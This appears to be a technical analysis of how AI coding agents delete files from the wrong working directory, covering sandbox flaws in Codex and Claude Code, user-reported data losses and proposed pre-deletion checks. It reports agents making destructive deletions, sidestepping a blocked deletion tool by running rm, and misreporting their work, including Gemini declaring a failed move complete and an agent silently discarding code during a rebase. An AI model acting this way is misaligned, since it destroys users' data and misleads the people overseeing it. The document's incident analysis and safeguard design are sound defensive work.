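According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the sandbox in **Codex** versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a working directory supplied by the model as the folder in which commands were allowed to write. The model could therefore change where commands were allowed to write, even to a folder outside the project. Version 0.39.0 fixes this by using the folder in which the user started the session, and it also converts the path to a standard form before comparing it. The flaw didn't affect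 the sandbox's restrictions on network access. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10.

Because of this flaw, a mistaken `workdir` could grant write access to the wrong directory. If a model had requested `rm -rf build` in another of Ana's projects, the sandbox might have treated that project as its new writable area. In the fixed version, the request would still name the wrong directory but would no longer change what the sandbox protects.

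Codex's code still did not fully separate the two kinds of directory. In a later change, OpenAI (2026) removed a special path called `:cwd` from an experimental permission system. The system also had `:project_roots`, and having both made it unclear which folder a permission started from. According to OpenAI's notes on the change, Codex still used the active working directory as its only project root, and a follow-up should represent the two separately.

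According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail* (2026), Claude Code before version 2.0.57 didn't properly check directory changes combined with writes to protected folders such as `.claude`, so an agent could change files there without the user's confirmation. The entry doesn't specify which starting directory the check used, but the description fits a check that evaluated the write from the directory before the `cd` instead of the one after it.

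Reliably exploiting this required getting untrusted text into the model's context, so the risk came mainly from attackers. But the underlying mistake was the same as Ana's, because the check and the command started from different directories. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) notes that users with automatic updates received the fix.

OpenCode made the permitted area too small. Its check treated every path outside the directory where the session was running as external. If a user started OpenCode in a subfolder, it asked for special permission to reach files elsewhere in the same Git worktree, including the project's own `.opencode` folder. One suggested fix was to check each path against the top of the worktree as well. As a workaround, users could start OpenCode in the project root.

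PicoClaw, a small open-source agent, could mistake a relative path for an absolute one because it searched the text of a command for paths that start with a slash. In `installer/build`, it could pick out `/build` and check a folder at the root of the file system instead of the one below the working directory. A patch from around May 2026 corrected the search and added a test for relative paths that contain a slash.

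| Agent | Directory used by the check | Correct directory | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | the one supplied by the model | the one in which the user started the session | allowed writes outside the project |
| Claude Code | apparently the one before the `cd` | the one after the `cd` | allowed writes to protected folders |
| OpenCode | the session's directory | the top of the Git worktree as well | asked about files in the same project |
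| PicoClaw | the root of the file system | the working directory | objected to legitimate relative paths |

The errors in Codex and Claude Code removed a protection without anyone noticing, which made them more dangerous than the false alarms in OpenCode and PicoClaw. The false alarms were visible, but they can still do harm if a user responds by switching off the check.

### Why a check cannot always follow a cd

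A checker that reads `cd installer && rm -rf build` can work out where the deletion will run, because the `&&` stops it if the `cd` fails. Other commands don't provide that certainty:

```
npm test && cd installer; rm -rf build
```

If the tests pass, the shell enters `installer` and deletes the hand-written scripts. If they fail, it stays in `/home/ana/shop` and deletes the compiled files. The only way to find out in advance is to run the tests, and the result might differ the next time.

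A checker can deal with this by keeping a set of possible directories instead of a single one. Let $D$ be the set before a `cd` to the path $p$, and let $R$ be the path lookup from the previous section. If the `cd` might not run or might fail, the new set contains the old directories as well as the new ones:

$$D' = D \cup \{R(d, p) : d \in D\}$$

A deletion with the written path $t$ is then within the permitted area $A$ only if this holds for every possible directory:

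$$R(d, t) \in A \quad \text{for all } d \in D'$$

For Ana, the set contains `/home/ana/shop` and `/home/ana/shop/installer`. Both possible targets are inside her project, so the checker can correctly report that the command won't delete anything outside the project. The checker still can't determine which `build` folder the command would delete.

The set of possible directories can grow quickly. With `cd a; cd b; cd c`, each step may succeed or fail, so there are up to eight. With `cd "$(cat target.txt)"`, the destination depends on what the file contains when the command runs, so the checker has to allow for every directory on the machine.

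Looking at the disk first narrows the possibilities, but an earlier part of the command may change the disk:

```
git switch packaging; cd installer; rm -rf build
```

Suppose `installer` exists only on the `packaging` branch. Before the command runs, the checker finds no such folder and predicts that the `cd` will fail. The `git switch` then creates the folder, the `cd` succeeds, and the deletion runs inside it.

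What a wildcard matches also depends on the directory. Claude Code normally treats `find` as read-only, but in Manual mode it asks for approval when the command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could match a file named like an option, such as `-delete`. The same `find` command could therefore list files in one directory and delete them in another.

Claude Code generally asks for approval when it can't settle such a question. For example, if a command changes directory and then sends its output to a file, Claude Code asks unless it can determine where that file will be. The exception is `/dev/null`, which is the same from any directory. An input file given by a relative path after a `cd` always needs approval, even if a rule covers the file. Claude Code also asks about commands that it can't fully parse or that are longer than 10,000 characters.

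VS Code likewise prompts for approval of writes outside the workspace, but only if it detects them. Microsoft warns that this detection is limited and that automatic terminal approval is "not a security boundary". VS Code also parses zsh and fish commands with a grammar written for Bash, which can miss differences in syntax.

Asking a person about an uncertain command is safer than guessing, but Ana can't predict the result of `npm test` either. If the prompt shows her only the command text, she has less information than the checker, which could at least list the two folders that `rm` might delete.

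## Reported deletions and what the record shows about their causes

Ana's and Ben's losses are clear cases of drift because the examples supply every fact about them. After a real deletion, someone has to reconstruct the facts from whatever survived. Drift is established as the cause only if the record contains all of these:

- the command, including its paths
- the actual directory when the command ran
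- the directory that the model or the approver assumed

Given the command, the directory it ran in and the directory it was assumed to run in, anyone can work out the command's target from each directory and compare both targets with what disappeared. The session transcript usually contains the command. The actual directory may appear in `pwd` output, an error message or the harness's own records. The assumed directory is harder to establish because that information has to come from the model's remarks or from the person who approved the command.

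If the damage is consistent with drift but the record lacks a fact needed to confirm it, drift is only a possible cause. Ruling drift out is often easier than confirming it, because the command alone can be enough. For example, `rm -rf ~/` targets the home directory regardless of the shell's working directory.

Few of the reported deletions pass this test. Many reports don't include the command, and several of the best-known losses had other causes.

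### A build folder in Claude Code

The clearest case is issue 17410 in Claude Code's public tracker. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, include it in a collection of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. According to their summary, the user interrupted the agent and the shell lost track of its directory. A deletion meant for `Builds/Xcode` then ran in the project root:

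```
(the shell is in Builds/Xcode)
(the user interrupts the agent)
rm -rf *
# assumed: Builds/Xcode
# actual:  the project root
```

Judging by its name, `Builds/Xcode` held files that a build tool could regenerate. Run in the project root, the same command deletes everything except hidden files. If the project used Git, its `.git` folder and all committed work should have survived, but uncommitted changes would have been lost.

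The interrupt changed the shell's working directory without a `cd`, as the timeouts and resets did in the earlier traces. The summary doesn't record whether anyone approved the deletion. If an approval prompt appeared, it would have shown `rm -rf *` whichever directory the shell was in.

This evidence is a one-line summary of one user's report, so it's not especially strong, and the user could be wrong about why the shell moved. But the command and the two directories are enough to establish drift, whatever caused it.

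### A repository lost with its history

Claude Code issue 34514 nearly meets the test. According to Zhong and colleagues, the agent ran `rm -rf` from the root of a repository instead of its build subfolder, with the sandbox disabled. This destroyed the `.git` folder and at least 76 commits that the user hadn't pushed to a server. The agent tried to recover through a rebase, which reapplies commits on a different starting point, but in doing so discarded all the code without mentioning it.

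The summary gives both directories but not the paths in the command. A plain `rm -rf *` would normally have spared `.git`, so the agent must have run something like `rm -rf "$PWD"` or named `.git` explicitly. If it used a written-out absolute path, the working directory wasn't the cause. Drift is still the most likely explanation because the report describes the wrong directory.

In July 2026, a Cursor user's `git reset --hard` ran in the wrong worktree. This user did supply all three facts, although the command rewrote a branch rather than deleting a folder. The user saw the fault with commands that needed approval, so a person probably approved this one.

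### The Gemini CLI loss of July 2025

Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, when it destroyed a folder of files. Gupta described the loss in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, posted under the name anuraag2601. Vanlightly, who had read the transcript, reports in *Remediation* that the post has since disappeared and gives the sequence of events.

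Gupta asked Gemini to rename the current directory and move its files into a new folder.

1. Gemini tried to create the new folder. The command failed, but Gemini assumed that it had worked.
2. Gemini moved the files, one at a time, to the folder that didn't exist.
3. It listed the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete.
4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked Gemini to undo the move. Gemini then looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

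The second step destroyed the files the same way Ben's thesis measurements were lost in the `archive` example. According to the AI Incident Database, which draws on Gupta's own analysis, the Windows `move` command renames a file if the destination doesn't exist, so only the last file survived.

According to Gemini's final message, quoted by commenters on anuraag2601's post, `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and security restrictions prevented Gemini from searching outside the project directory. If the surviving file was there, Gemini couldn't have found it.

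Gemini destroyed the files because it acted as if a missing destination folder existed. This was a mistake about location but probably not drift, since the same commands would have destroyed the same files even from the expected directory, as long as the folder was missing.

Vanlightly reports that the `mkdir` command failed, so directory drift doesn't appear to be the cause. Drift would be the explanation if `mkdir` had created the folder in one directory and the moves had run from another. Vanlightly calls the underlying problem "mental model drift", which covers any gap between an agent's beliefs about a machine and the machine's actual state, including both directory drift and believing in a nonexistent folder.

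Vanlightly doesn't say whether Gupta approved the commands. An approver who knew the folder was missing could have stopped the moves, but could not have learned that from the command text.

### Conflicting accounts of issue 10077

Mike Wolak filed Claude Code issue 10077 on October 21, 2025, after losing every file that Wolak's account owned. Secondary accounts disagree about the command and even about the operating system:

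- Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, puts the loss on Ubuntu under WSL2, a way of running Linux on Windows. In its account, `rm -rf` started from the root, and the logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`.
- Yurukusa, in *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, describes a Mac on which the agent ran `rm -rf ~/` while cleaning up an old repository.
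- Zhong and colleagues write that `rm -rf` ran "from root" and that the logs didn't capture the exact command.

Yurukusa has probably mixed up two incidents. The Mac, the old repository and the `~/` in Yurukusa's account all match a loss from December 2025. An `rm -rf ~/` also wouldn't explain the error messages about `/bin` and `/boot`, because those directories are outside the home directory.

"From root" still leaves several possibilities:

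```
rm -rf /*        # from any directory
rm -rf *         # with the shell in /
rm -rf ../*      # with the shell in /home or /tmp
```

The first uses absolute paths, so it would exclude drift. The other two could easily be drift, if the agent thought it was inside a project. All of them attempt to delete the same files, but the error messages would differ slightly, because `rm` repeats each path in the form it received:

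```
rm: cannot remove '/bin': Permission denied
rm: cannot remove 'bin': Permission denied
rm: cannot remove '../bin': Permission denied
```

Docker writes the folder names with a leading slash, which suggests the first command was run. But Docker may have added the slash, because people normally write `/bin` that way. A few lines copied exactly from the log could show whether drift was the cause, even if they didn't include the command.

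Wolak had left the permission prompts on. Docker blames Claude Code for not detecting, before the user gave approval, how far the command would expand. This implies that Wolak approved something, but it doesn't show what the prompt contained.

### Deleted Documents folders in Cursor

Two threads on Cursor's forum describe the loss of a Documents folder. The full title of the first, *Critical incident*, says that the agent "left repository" before the deletion. This wording suggests that the agent ran `cd`, but it could also have deleted `Documents` by its absolute path from inside the repository.

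Cursor's staff called destructive commands outside the repository a known issue. They said the editor's protection for external files covers its own editing tools but not shell commands such as `rm` or `git clean -fdx`. Cursor on Windows also lacked the extra sandbox layer it uses on macOS. If Auto-Run is on or the command is on the allowlist, no one has to approve the deletion. These gaps explain why nothing stopped the command, but not why it targeted `Documents`.

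The second thread, *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, describes two losses. The user was working in Cursor 3.13.25 when the repository and everything else in its parent folder disappeared. The user cloned the repository again and asked the agent to fix a build problem, and soon afterwards the same thing happened. The user saw no prompt either time and hadn't asked the agent to delete anything.

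The user reported losing a repository and its neighbors, which is what Ben's `rm -rf ../*` deletes when it runs from the project root instead of a subfolder. The same clean-up, repeated during another build fix, could also explain the loss. But so could `rm -rf` with the parent folder's absolute path, and the user had no command to show. Cursor's staff couldn't tell which agent was responsible because the user had mentioned both Claude Code and Cursor. The user also wondered whether macOS was to blame.

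### Codex on Windows

In March 2026, users of the Codex app for Windows reported large data losses in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. One user, telecartme, lost more than 370 GB, including personal files, programs and games, after adding a single project folder and turning on Full Access. Another, Staticaliza, lost about 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project.

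Full Access was common in the reported deletions, but at least one user had the default permissions. That user was removing empty folders when an error message about the sandbox appeared, just before the files began to disappear.

Telecartme suspected that Codex had failed to enforce the working directory. Tej, a member of the support team, asked for the project's path, the preceding prompt, the logs or command history, and whether the deletion had needed manual approval. Those answers would have provided much of the evidence needed to establish the cause, but telecartme had no further technical details to give because the deletion had destroyed the app's chat history and possibly its logs. Larger deletions are generally harder to explain because they are more likely to destroy the records of what happened.

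One reply in the same thread sounds more like drift. Codex was working in a folder called `00_DRAFTS` when, in the user's words, it "jumped up one level" and deleted every folder whose name started with 0. A pattern such as `0*` would explain this odd selection:

| Directory | What `0*` matches |
| --- | --- |
| `00_DRAFTS` | items inside it whose names start with 0 |
| its parent | `00_DRAFTS` and every other folder whose name starts with 0 |

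But the agent could also have run the command from the parent folder on purpose, using a pattern that was a careless abbreviation of `00_DRAFTS` itself. The user doesn't quote the command.

*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* does include the exact command. Codex wanted to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` from a workspace called `data_scrubbing`:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
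```

`rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and its contents without a confirmation prompt. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it hit its time limit, and by then almost everything in the workspace was gone.

Working-directory drift doesn't explain the emptied workspace, even though the folder name is relative. From the wrong directory, `rmdir` would have either failed to find `qa,comma` or deleted another folder with that name.

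The user suspects that the name got lost as the command passed through PowerShell and `cmd`, leaving `rmdir` to delete the current directory. PowerShell may instead have cut the command off at `rmdir /s /q \`, because it doesn't use a backslash to escape a quotation mark. A lone backslash means the root of the current drive, so the time limit may have stopped the command before it deleted the rest of the drive. Under either explanation, the deletion resulted from the quoting rather than the working directory.

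### Other reports with missing facts

Claude Code issue 18883 is the closest to Ana's case in terms of approval. According to Yurukusa, a developer approved deleting one test script, and the agent deleted several Python scripts in a different directory. Drift could explain this if both directories contained scripts with similar names. But the agent may simply have deleted more than the developer approved, which is how Yurukusa interprets it.

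Zhong and colleagues also list issue 33850, in which several copies of Claude Code were working at once. One ran `git reset --hard origin/main` in the main working directory and destroyed two days of uncommitted work. This was a wrong-directory error if that copy was supposed to be in its own worktree, but the summary doesn't include the intended directory.

In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a user reported losing a workspace that another agent, OMP, had been using. The user asked whether Cursor's command-line tool might have left behind shell settings that affected a later clean-up, and whether any clean-up path depended on the current directory. Cursor's staff replied that the Cursor sandbox couldn't have issued the deletion.

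The Antigravity *Bug Report* contains no example command or path and doesn't mention a deletion, so it's only weak evidence that the agent runs commands in the wrong project.

The table compares the cases in which drift is established or possible.

| Case | Command | Actual directory | Assumed directory | Did anyone approve it? | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code 17410 | `rm -rf *` | project root | `Builds/Xcode` | unknown | established |
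| Claude Code 34514 | `rm -rf`, paths unknown | repository root | build subfolder | unknown | very likely |
| Claude Code 10077 | `rm -rf`, paths unknown | unknown | unknown | apparently | possible |
| Claude Code 18883 | unknown | unknown | unknown | yes, for one other file | possible |
| Claude Code 33850 | `git reset --hard origin/main` | main working directory | unknown | unknown | possible |
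| Cursor, first Documents thread | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | possible |
| Cursor, second Documents thread | unknown | unknown | unknown | no prompt seen | possible |
| Codex, `00_DRAFTS` | unknown | perhaps its parent | perhaps `00_DRAFTS` | unknown | possible |
| OMP workspace | a clean-up command | unknown | unknown | unknown | possible |

### Deletions that had other causes

Many of these losses happened during routine clean-up, as drift losses do, so the circumstances alone can be misleading.

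| Case | What went wrong | Did anyone approve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, November 2025 (issue 12637) | an unquoted `~`, meant for a folder with that name | unknown |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | a literal `~/` at the end of the command | unknown |
| Codex with GPT-5.6, reported July 2026 | the model deleted `$HOME` instead of a temporary folder | mostly ran without review |
| Claude Code on Windows (issue 29249) | the deletion followed junctions out of the project | unknown |
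| Claude Code under WSL2 | the shell filled in a variable too early | apparently not |
| Cursor on Windows | a backslash before a quotation mark changed the target to the drive root | unknown |
| Codex on Windows, `qa,comma` | probably lost or misread quotation marks | unknown |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | the destination folder didn't exist | unknown |

The December case is worth looking at closely because part of the command did depend on the working directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own reading of the log, which contained this line:

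```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three paths were relative, so drift could have changed what they referred to. The fourth referred to the home directory regardless of the shell's working directory, and it caused the damage. Without the log, people would have known only that an agent deleted a home directory while cleaning up a repository, a description that also fits drift.

Docker reports that in the November case, Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and then tried to remove it without quoting the name.

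OpenAI looked into a handful of reports of the GPT-5.6 deletions, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux that Willison (2026) reproduces. In the most common pattern, the model tried to set `HOME` to a temporary directory and then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. Codex was usually in full access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review.

Sottiaux doesn't explain why changing `HOME` didn't protect the old directory. The model may have changed `HOME` in one command and deleted `$HOME` in another, after a new shell had restored the original value. The change would then have been lost just as a `cd` is lost when the next command runs in a new shell. Even then, the working directory wouldn't have affected what was deleted, because `$HOME` normally expands to an absolute path.

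A Windows junction is a folder entry that leads to another folder, much like a symbolic link. In issue 29249, Claude Code was removing worktrees from a project that contained junctions. According to Zhong and colleagues, it followed the junctions and permanently deleted folders in the user's Windows profile.

The CyberSec Guru describes a clean-up of an application's cache under WSL2. The agent used `find` to locate the cache folders and passed each one to a second shell, which ran a deletion containing this path:

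```
"$1"/*
```

`$1` was supposed to hold the name of the folder that `find` had located. But the agent put the second shell's command in double quotes, so the first shell replaced `$1` with an empty string before `find` started, and the path became `/*`, the top level of the file system. Single quotes would have left `$1` for the second shell to fill in. The search started from an absolute path, so an earlier `cd` couldn't have caused this.

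*[Windows] Agent Shell* reports the Cursor case in the table. The path had a backslash just before its closing quotation mark. Windows programs can read that combination as a literal quotation mark, so the path didn't end there, and `rmdir` deleted from the root of the drive.

### What the 290 reports count

Zhong and colleagues gathered their reports from February 2024 to March 2026 to find out how agents misuse files and why existing protections fail. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US vulnerability database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28, and eight other tools for the remaining 35. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

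The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labeled the first 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

Among the incidents and attacks, 39% involved deletion, 44% involved overwriting or other writes, and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was partly or wholly irreversible. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

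The classification of causes has no category for a wrong working directory. Its main headings are the model, the harness and the user, and one report can count under several. A drift case could fit into any of these categories:

| Category | Reports | How drift could fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: wrong scope | 50 | the command deletes more than the task required |
| Model: incorrect tool use | 27 | the model forgets an earlier `cd` |
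| Harness: filter that ignores effects | 52 | a rule allows the text `rm -rf build` in any directory |
| User: uninformative approval | 31 | the prompt doesn't identify the folder |

These numbers don't set a limit on how common drift is, and neither do the bug-tracker categories discussed earlier. The 42% share of harm outside the project doesn't set one either, because wrong-directory errors can also cause damage inside the project, as the summaries of issues 17410 and 34514 describe.

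The classification suits the researchers' purpose of finding where protections fail. Ana's case would count as a failure of both the model, which lost track of the directory, and the prompt, which didn't show it. To count drift, the researchers would also have had to record the actual and assumed directories for each report, and many reports don't include them.

### Why user reports cannot give a rate

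User reports can't tell us how often agents' deletions run in the wrong directory, because they give neither the number of wrong-directory deletions nor the total number of deletions. Users don't report successful deletions, so 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex can't show which tool is safer. The difference could come from how many people use each tool, how much they let the agent do, or where they go to complain.

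Drift that does no lasting damage is also unlikely to appear in the record. For example, if a command deletes compiled files that the next build replaces, the user may never know. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but that figure covers only cases that someone eventually discovered. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user remained unaware.

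People who report dramatic losses with similar symptoms may treat those losses as one fault. In the thread about Codex for Windows, a user called their own loss at least the third confirmed case of the same behavior. The three losses looked alike, but none of the reports included a command, so the losses could have had three different causes or all come from a single quoting error.

A complete log from ordinary use would be better evidence. Yurukusa kept one with 3,529 entries and found two harmful actions, one of which was `rm -rf ./backup`. The total number of entries makes it possible to calculate a rate of harmful actions. But `./backup` is a relative path, and Yurukusa doesn't say which directory the shell was in, so the command alone can't show whether it deleted the right folder. Nothing suggests that it deleted the wrong one, and the folder was recoverable from Git.

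Issue 8856 in Zhong and colleagues' collection is a complaint that Claude Code's Bash tool at one point created temporary files to track the working directory and never deleted them, so that more than 500 accumulated each day. After a deletion, these files might have provided the missing record of where the shell had been, as long as the command had not deleted the files in `/tmp` too.

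## Ways to prevent the damage and what each leaves uncovered

Developers can use a log of the shell's directory to explain a deletion, but not to reverse it. To prevent the deletion, they can change how the command is written, change the shell tool, or add a check just before the deletion. If those measures fail, a sandbox can limit the damage and restoring a snapshot can undo it.

### Absolute paths

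In Ana's project, `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build` deletes the same compiled files no matter which directory the shell is in. The approval prompt also shows her the whole path, and a saved approval for that exact command can't later apply to the `build` folder in `installer`.

The best-known evidence for requiring absolute paths comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). Anthropic's engineers were building an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in Python projects, and found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths once the agent had left the root directory. They changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the model then used it "flawlessly".

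Requiring absolute paths didn't cover deletions in the shell. *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by Anthropic in January 2025, describes the agent's two tools. The requirement applied to the Edit Tool, which views and changes files. The Bash Tool's only input was a command, so it would still have accepted a relative path, as in `rm -rf build`. Neither post gives error counts, and the model is now two years old. No later study appears to have measured how much absolute paths help with shell commands.

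An absolute path can also be wrong. If an agent lists the contents of `installer`, sees `build`, and joins that name to the project root instead of to `installer`, it gets a valid path to the wrong folder. CLI Agent Spec recommends that command-line tools print absolute paths so that agents can copy them instead of constructing them. *The blast radius principle* (2026), an article about checking destructive commands, notes that an absolute path copied from one machine may lead to an unintended folder on another.

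Absolute paths can cause extra prompts too. The bug report *Subagents should use project-local relative paths for repo operations* says that OpenCode can treat an absolute path as outside the project even when it leads inside. The main agent then waits for permission while the subagent appears to hang. Relative paths, which the report recommends, would avoid the prompts but bring back the risk of drift. OpenCode would be safer if it resolved both kinds of path before checking them.

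### Conditions inside the command

A command can also make the deletion depend on reaching the right folder:

```
(cd /home/ana/shop/installer && rm -rf build)
```

In `(cd /absolute/path && rm -rf build)`, the absolute path works from any directory, the `&&` prevents the deletion if `cd` fails, and the parentheses keep the directory change from affecting later commands. The command still deletes the wrong folder if the model chose the wrong path for `cd`. The `&&` also doesn't help if `cd` succeeds but goes to an unexpected directory. For example, `cd $OUT` goes to the home directory when `OUT` is empty.

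Bash has a separate guard for empty variables:

```
(rm -rf "${OUT:?}/build")
```

If `OUT` is empty or unset, Bash prints an error and never starts `rm`. The similar setting `set -u` catches unset variables but not empty ones. In a live shell that reads commands from a pipe, the parentheses keep the error from ending the whole shell. But the guard accepts any other value. If `OUT` contains `installer`, the path is relative again, and its target depends on the working directory.

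Some commands can list what they would delete. *The blast radius principle* recommends running `git clean -fdxn` before `git clean -fdx`, since the added `n` makes Git print the list without deleting anything. In Ben's project root, the list would include `.env`. The list shows what the second command will delete only if both commands run in the same directory, and a reset between them could change the directory.

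All these forms work only if the model writes them. A user can ask for them in a file of standing instructions, but Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. In 38 of these the model ignored an instruction it still had, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction when shortening a long session, with some reports involving both. A better model might fix the first problem, but it can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

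### Directory handling in the tool

If every request includes a directory field, the model doesn't have to keep track of an old `cd`, as long as it fills in the field correctly and the harness runs the command in that directory. Returning to the project root after every command is simpler. nikiforovall recommends the Claude Code setting that does this, because Claude writes commands as if its earlier `cd` hadn't lasted. With the setting on, `cd installer` would not have affected Ana's later deletion.

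A model that does expect its `cd` to last would have the opposite problem. Suppose Ben's agent wants to empty the scratch folder:

```
cd /home/ben/projects/shop/tmp/work
rm -rf *
# assumed: /home/ben/projects/shop/tmp/work
# actual:  /home/ben/projects/shop
```

These commands delete 40 scratch files in a live shell, but 1,429 files, including all the source code, if the working directory resets to the project root between them. Claude Code adds a notice when it resets the directory after a `cd` outside the project, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention a notice for this setting.

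Models probably differ in whether they write commands as if the working directory persists, since nikiforovall's experience was the opposite of what Roman and Roman assume in arguing for persistence. Either rule can work if the model is told which one applies, so the tool's description should state the rule and the output should confirm it.

CLI Agent Spec's advice for this is to include the current directory in the output. After `cd installer`, the model might receive:

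```
(no output)
directory: /home/ana/shop/installer
```

If the harness had added this line to every result, it would have appeared eleven times before Ana's agent proposed the deletion. The harness has to get the path from the shell or the operating system after the command finishes. Cursor's faulty shell tool repeated the requested directory instead, so its output was misleading.

Even a correct line may not prevent the damage. If the model requests `cd installer` and `rm -rf build` in one response, it writes the deletion before it receives the line. It could also overlook the line, as the small models in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment overlooked the most recent announcement. Ana wouldn't see the line if she read only the approval prompts.

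### Commands for the user

In 2026, Claude Code and Codex added commands that let a user move a session to another directory without restarting it. Claude Code gained `/cd` in version 2.1.169, released between June 8 and 12. The command keeps the conversation and adds the new directory's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the agent. If the user hasn't worked in the directory before, Claude Code asks whether to trust it.

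Codex followed in August with `/cd` and `/pwd`. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.148.0-alpha.21* (2026) lists both commands in a test version from August 17, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026) dates the full release to August 20. Before that, Codex users had to quit, change directory in the terminal and start or resume a session. GitHub says its Copilot CLI has a comparable command, `/cwd`.

These commands can prevent one kind of drift. When Ben finishes with `shop` and moves on to `blog`, he can use `/cd` to move the whole session instead of asking the agent to work in a folder outside its project. According to *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0*, when Codex summarizes a long conversation after a `/cd`, the summary includes the current directory. This should make the model less likely to lose track of the move.

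But `/cd` also changes the meaning of relative paths already in the conversation. If the agent made a plan in `shop` to "delete `build` at the end", `build` would refer to a folder in `blog` after the move. With an explicit move, both the user and the model can at least see the change.

Checking the directory is harder. Anthropic's command list for Claude Code has no `/pwd`, and Codex's `/pwd` prints the session's root rather than the shell's current directory. Someone who suspects drift can ask the agent to run the shell's own `pwd`. Ana had no reason to suspect it, so she probably wouldn't have used any of these commands.

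### A check just before the deletion

When an agent changes directory and later uses a relative path, the person, the model and the permission check can each be working from a different absolute path, as Huang points out. A harness can avoid this by working out the targets once, showing them to the approver, and then deleting exactly those targets. In outline:

```
plan(command):
    dir = the shell's actual directory
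    names = the command's paths, after expanding ~, variables
            and wildcards in dir
    if any name is empty or uncertain: refuse
    for each name:
        target = its absolute path, following links in parent folders
        if target does not exist: refuse
        if target is, or contains, a protected folder: refuse
        if target is outside the project: refuse
        record target, its file count and its file-system ID
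    return dir and the recorded targets

delete(command):
    approved = plan(command)
    show approved, and stop unless the approver agrees
    if plan(command) differs from approved: start again
    delete the targets in approved
```

The protected folders include the root of the file system, the user's home directory, the project root and the shell's current directory. A file-system ID is a pair of numbers that identifies a folder, even if another folder later takes its name.

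For Ben's `rm -rf ../*`, the plan would contain:

| Target | Files | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/home/ben/projects/blog` | 420 | refused, outside the project |
| `/home/ben/projects/shop` | 1,430 | refused, project root |
| `/home/ben/projects/thesis` | 1,150 | refused, outside the project |

Ben wouldn't have to spot the mistake, because the harness would refuse the command. It would also refuse `rm -rf build` in `shop/src`, where there is no `build` folder. `rm -f` reports success when its target is missing, but a refusal would give the model a reason to check its directory.

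Ana's command would pass every test in the plan because `installer/build` is an ordinary folder inside her project. The check would help her only by listing the folder's full path and file count. *The blast radius principle* also distinguishes between a target being inside the project and the user wanting to delete it. It suggests asking the user to type a confirmation tied to the list instead of a simple yes or no. That seems sensible for folders with no backup, but if Ana had to do it for every clean-up, she would soon type the confirmation without reading the list.

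The second call to `plan` catches a `cd` that runs while the prompt is open and any new files that a wildcard would match. Codex's session approvals reportedly compare directories in a similar way when a command comes up again. The last line of the outline deletes the recorded targets rather than running the original command, which would make the shell expand `../*` again.

Paths are easy to check incorrectly. *The blast radius principle* publishes a working function for part of this check, along with mistakes from its earlier versions. Comparing the beginnings of paths as text would place `/project-backup` inside `/project`. Another mistake was to simplify a path before following its links. In this example, `escape` is a link to `outside/branch`:

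```
trusted/escape/../victim

simplified as text:       trusted/victim
as the system reads it:   outside/victim
```

The corrected function avoids the problem by refusing any path that contains `..`. It also refuses wildcards, variables and `~` instead of expanding them. Its tests cover 70 outcomes and detect eight deliberately introduced faults. They show that the logic works on a small set of test folders, but they didn't involve an agent or delete anything.

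The check also depends on a correct project root. If Ben had started the agent in `/home/ben/projects`, both `blog` and `thesis` would count as part of the project, and the function would not refuse either one.

A larger gap is that the harness can check only the deletions it recognizes. A build script or a Python program can delete files without `rm` appearing in the command. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, shell commands bypassed rules that covered only the harness's own file tools. In some, the harness blocked its built-in deletion tool and the agent used `rm` instead. A harness could build this check into a dedicated deletion tool, but it would still need protection against everything else that runs in the shell.

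### Deleting through an open directory

A short time still passes between the second call to `plan` and the deletion. If a background process replaces `installer` with a link to `/srv/shared` during that time, the approved path, `/home/ana/shop/installer/build`, will lead to `/srv/shared/build`, and a program that deletes by path will delete that folder.

A program can avoid this by opening the directory first. The operating system then gives it a handle, a number that refers to the directory itself instead of its name. If another process renames the directory or puts a link in its place, the handle still leads to the original. For Ana's folder, the harness would:

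1. Open the root of the file system, then each folder down to `installer`, refusing links.
2. Open `build` through the handle for `installer`, again refusing a link.
3. Compare the file-system ID of `build` with the approved one, and ask again if they differ.
4. Delete the contents of `build` through its handle.
5. Remove the empty `build` folder through the handle for `installer`.

*The blast radius principle* recommends the POSIX functions `openat` and `unlinkat` for deletion but doesn't implement it. The option that refuses links protects only the last part of a path, so the harness has to open one folder at a time, including the subfolders of `build`.

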